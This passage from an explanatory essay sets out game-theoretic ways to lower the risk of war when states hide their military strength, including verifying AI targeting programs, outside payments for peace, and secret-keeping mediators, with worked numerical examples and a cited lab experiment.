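How much an inspection could help an enemy in battle depends on what is inspected. Counting missiles or chips reveals little of use, and checking a ship's cargo reveals even less. Inspecting a target-recognition program is riskier, because it is hard to learn how good the program is without also learning how to fool it. If researchers can find a way for B to prove how well a program performs without revealing how it works, that would help more than any hotline.

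### Paying for peace

An outside power could pay the two sides to settle. With a total cost of 8 dollars and a threshold of 15, a subsidy of 7 is enough to make a peaceful split possible, with 60 dollars for B and 47 for A. But if A makes the offer, it will gamble on offering less than 60, and the chance of war falls only from 73 to 50 percent. The outsider would have to pay 22 dollars to get A to make an offer that B is sure to accept.

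US aid to Egypt and Israel since their 1979 peace treaty is something like this. For a dispute between the United States and China, it is hard to think of anyone rich enough to pay. A standing offer of payment would also give states a reason to start disputes.

### A mediator who keeps secrets

A mediator with no money or enforcement power can still reduce the risk that comes from hidden strength. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani proved this in *Mediation and Peace* (2015), using the same mathematics as Fey and Ramsay.

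In the earlier example, each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. If war costs each side 12 dollars, the total of 24 is below the threshold of 30, so some risk of war is unavoidable. Suppose first that the two governments talk directly and say openly how strong they are. A strong state that hears its rival is weak won't take less than 80 − 12 = 68 dollars. That leaves the weak state at most 32, so weak states will claim to be strong unless doing so is risky. To keep them honest, talks have to break down about 86 percent of the time when both states say they are strong. Overall, war follows 21 percent of the time.

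A mediator can hear the claims in private and reveal only a proposal. When one state is strong and the other weak, it usually proposes 68–32, but two times in nine it proposes an even split. It also proposes an even split to some pairs of strong states. A strong state offered 50 dollars therefore thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is weak. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 68 = 50 dollars to it, the same as the offer, so it has no reason to refuse. Because strong states get a little less, weak states are less tempted to lie, and talks between two strong states need to fail only two-thirds of the time. The overall chance of war drops to 17 percent.

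A mediator helps by not always telling a strong state that its rival is weak. Hörner and colleagues find that mediation beats direct talks when the conflict is intense or the uncertainty is large. They also find that an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would do no better than a mediator who can only recommend one.

But the mediator must let most talks between strong states collapse, although it could propose an even split that both would accept. If governments expected it to propose that split, weak ones would go back to claiming strength. Both sides must also trust the mediator with secrets about their forces, and they may guard secrets about AI systems most closely.

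*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money, each knowing only their own strength, which determined what they would get from a fight. Some sent messages about their strength to each other, and others to a mediator. People were significantly more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts. But they didn't reach peace more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the best possible program.

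The researchers attribute this to small departures from complete honesty, which barely lowered the participants' payoffs but led to much more conflict. In the example above, a strong state is indifferent between accepting an even split and fighting. If a few weak states claim to be strong, the chance that the strong state's rival is weak rises above 40 percent, so the strong state fights.
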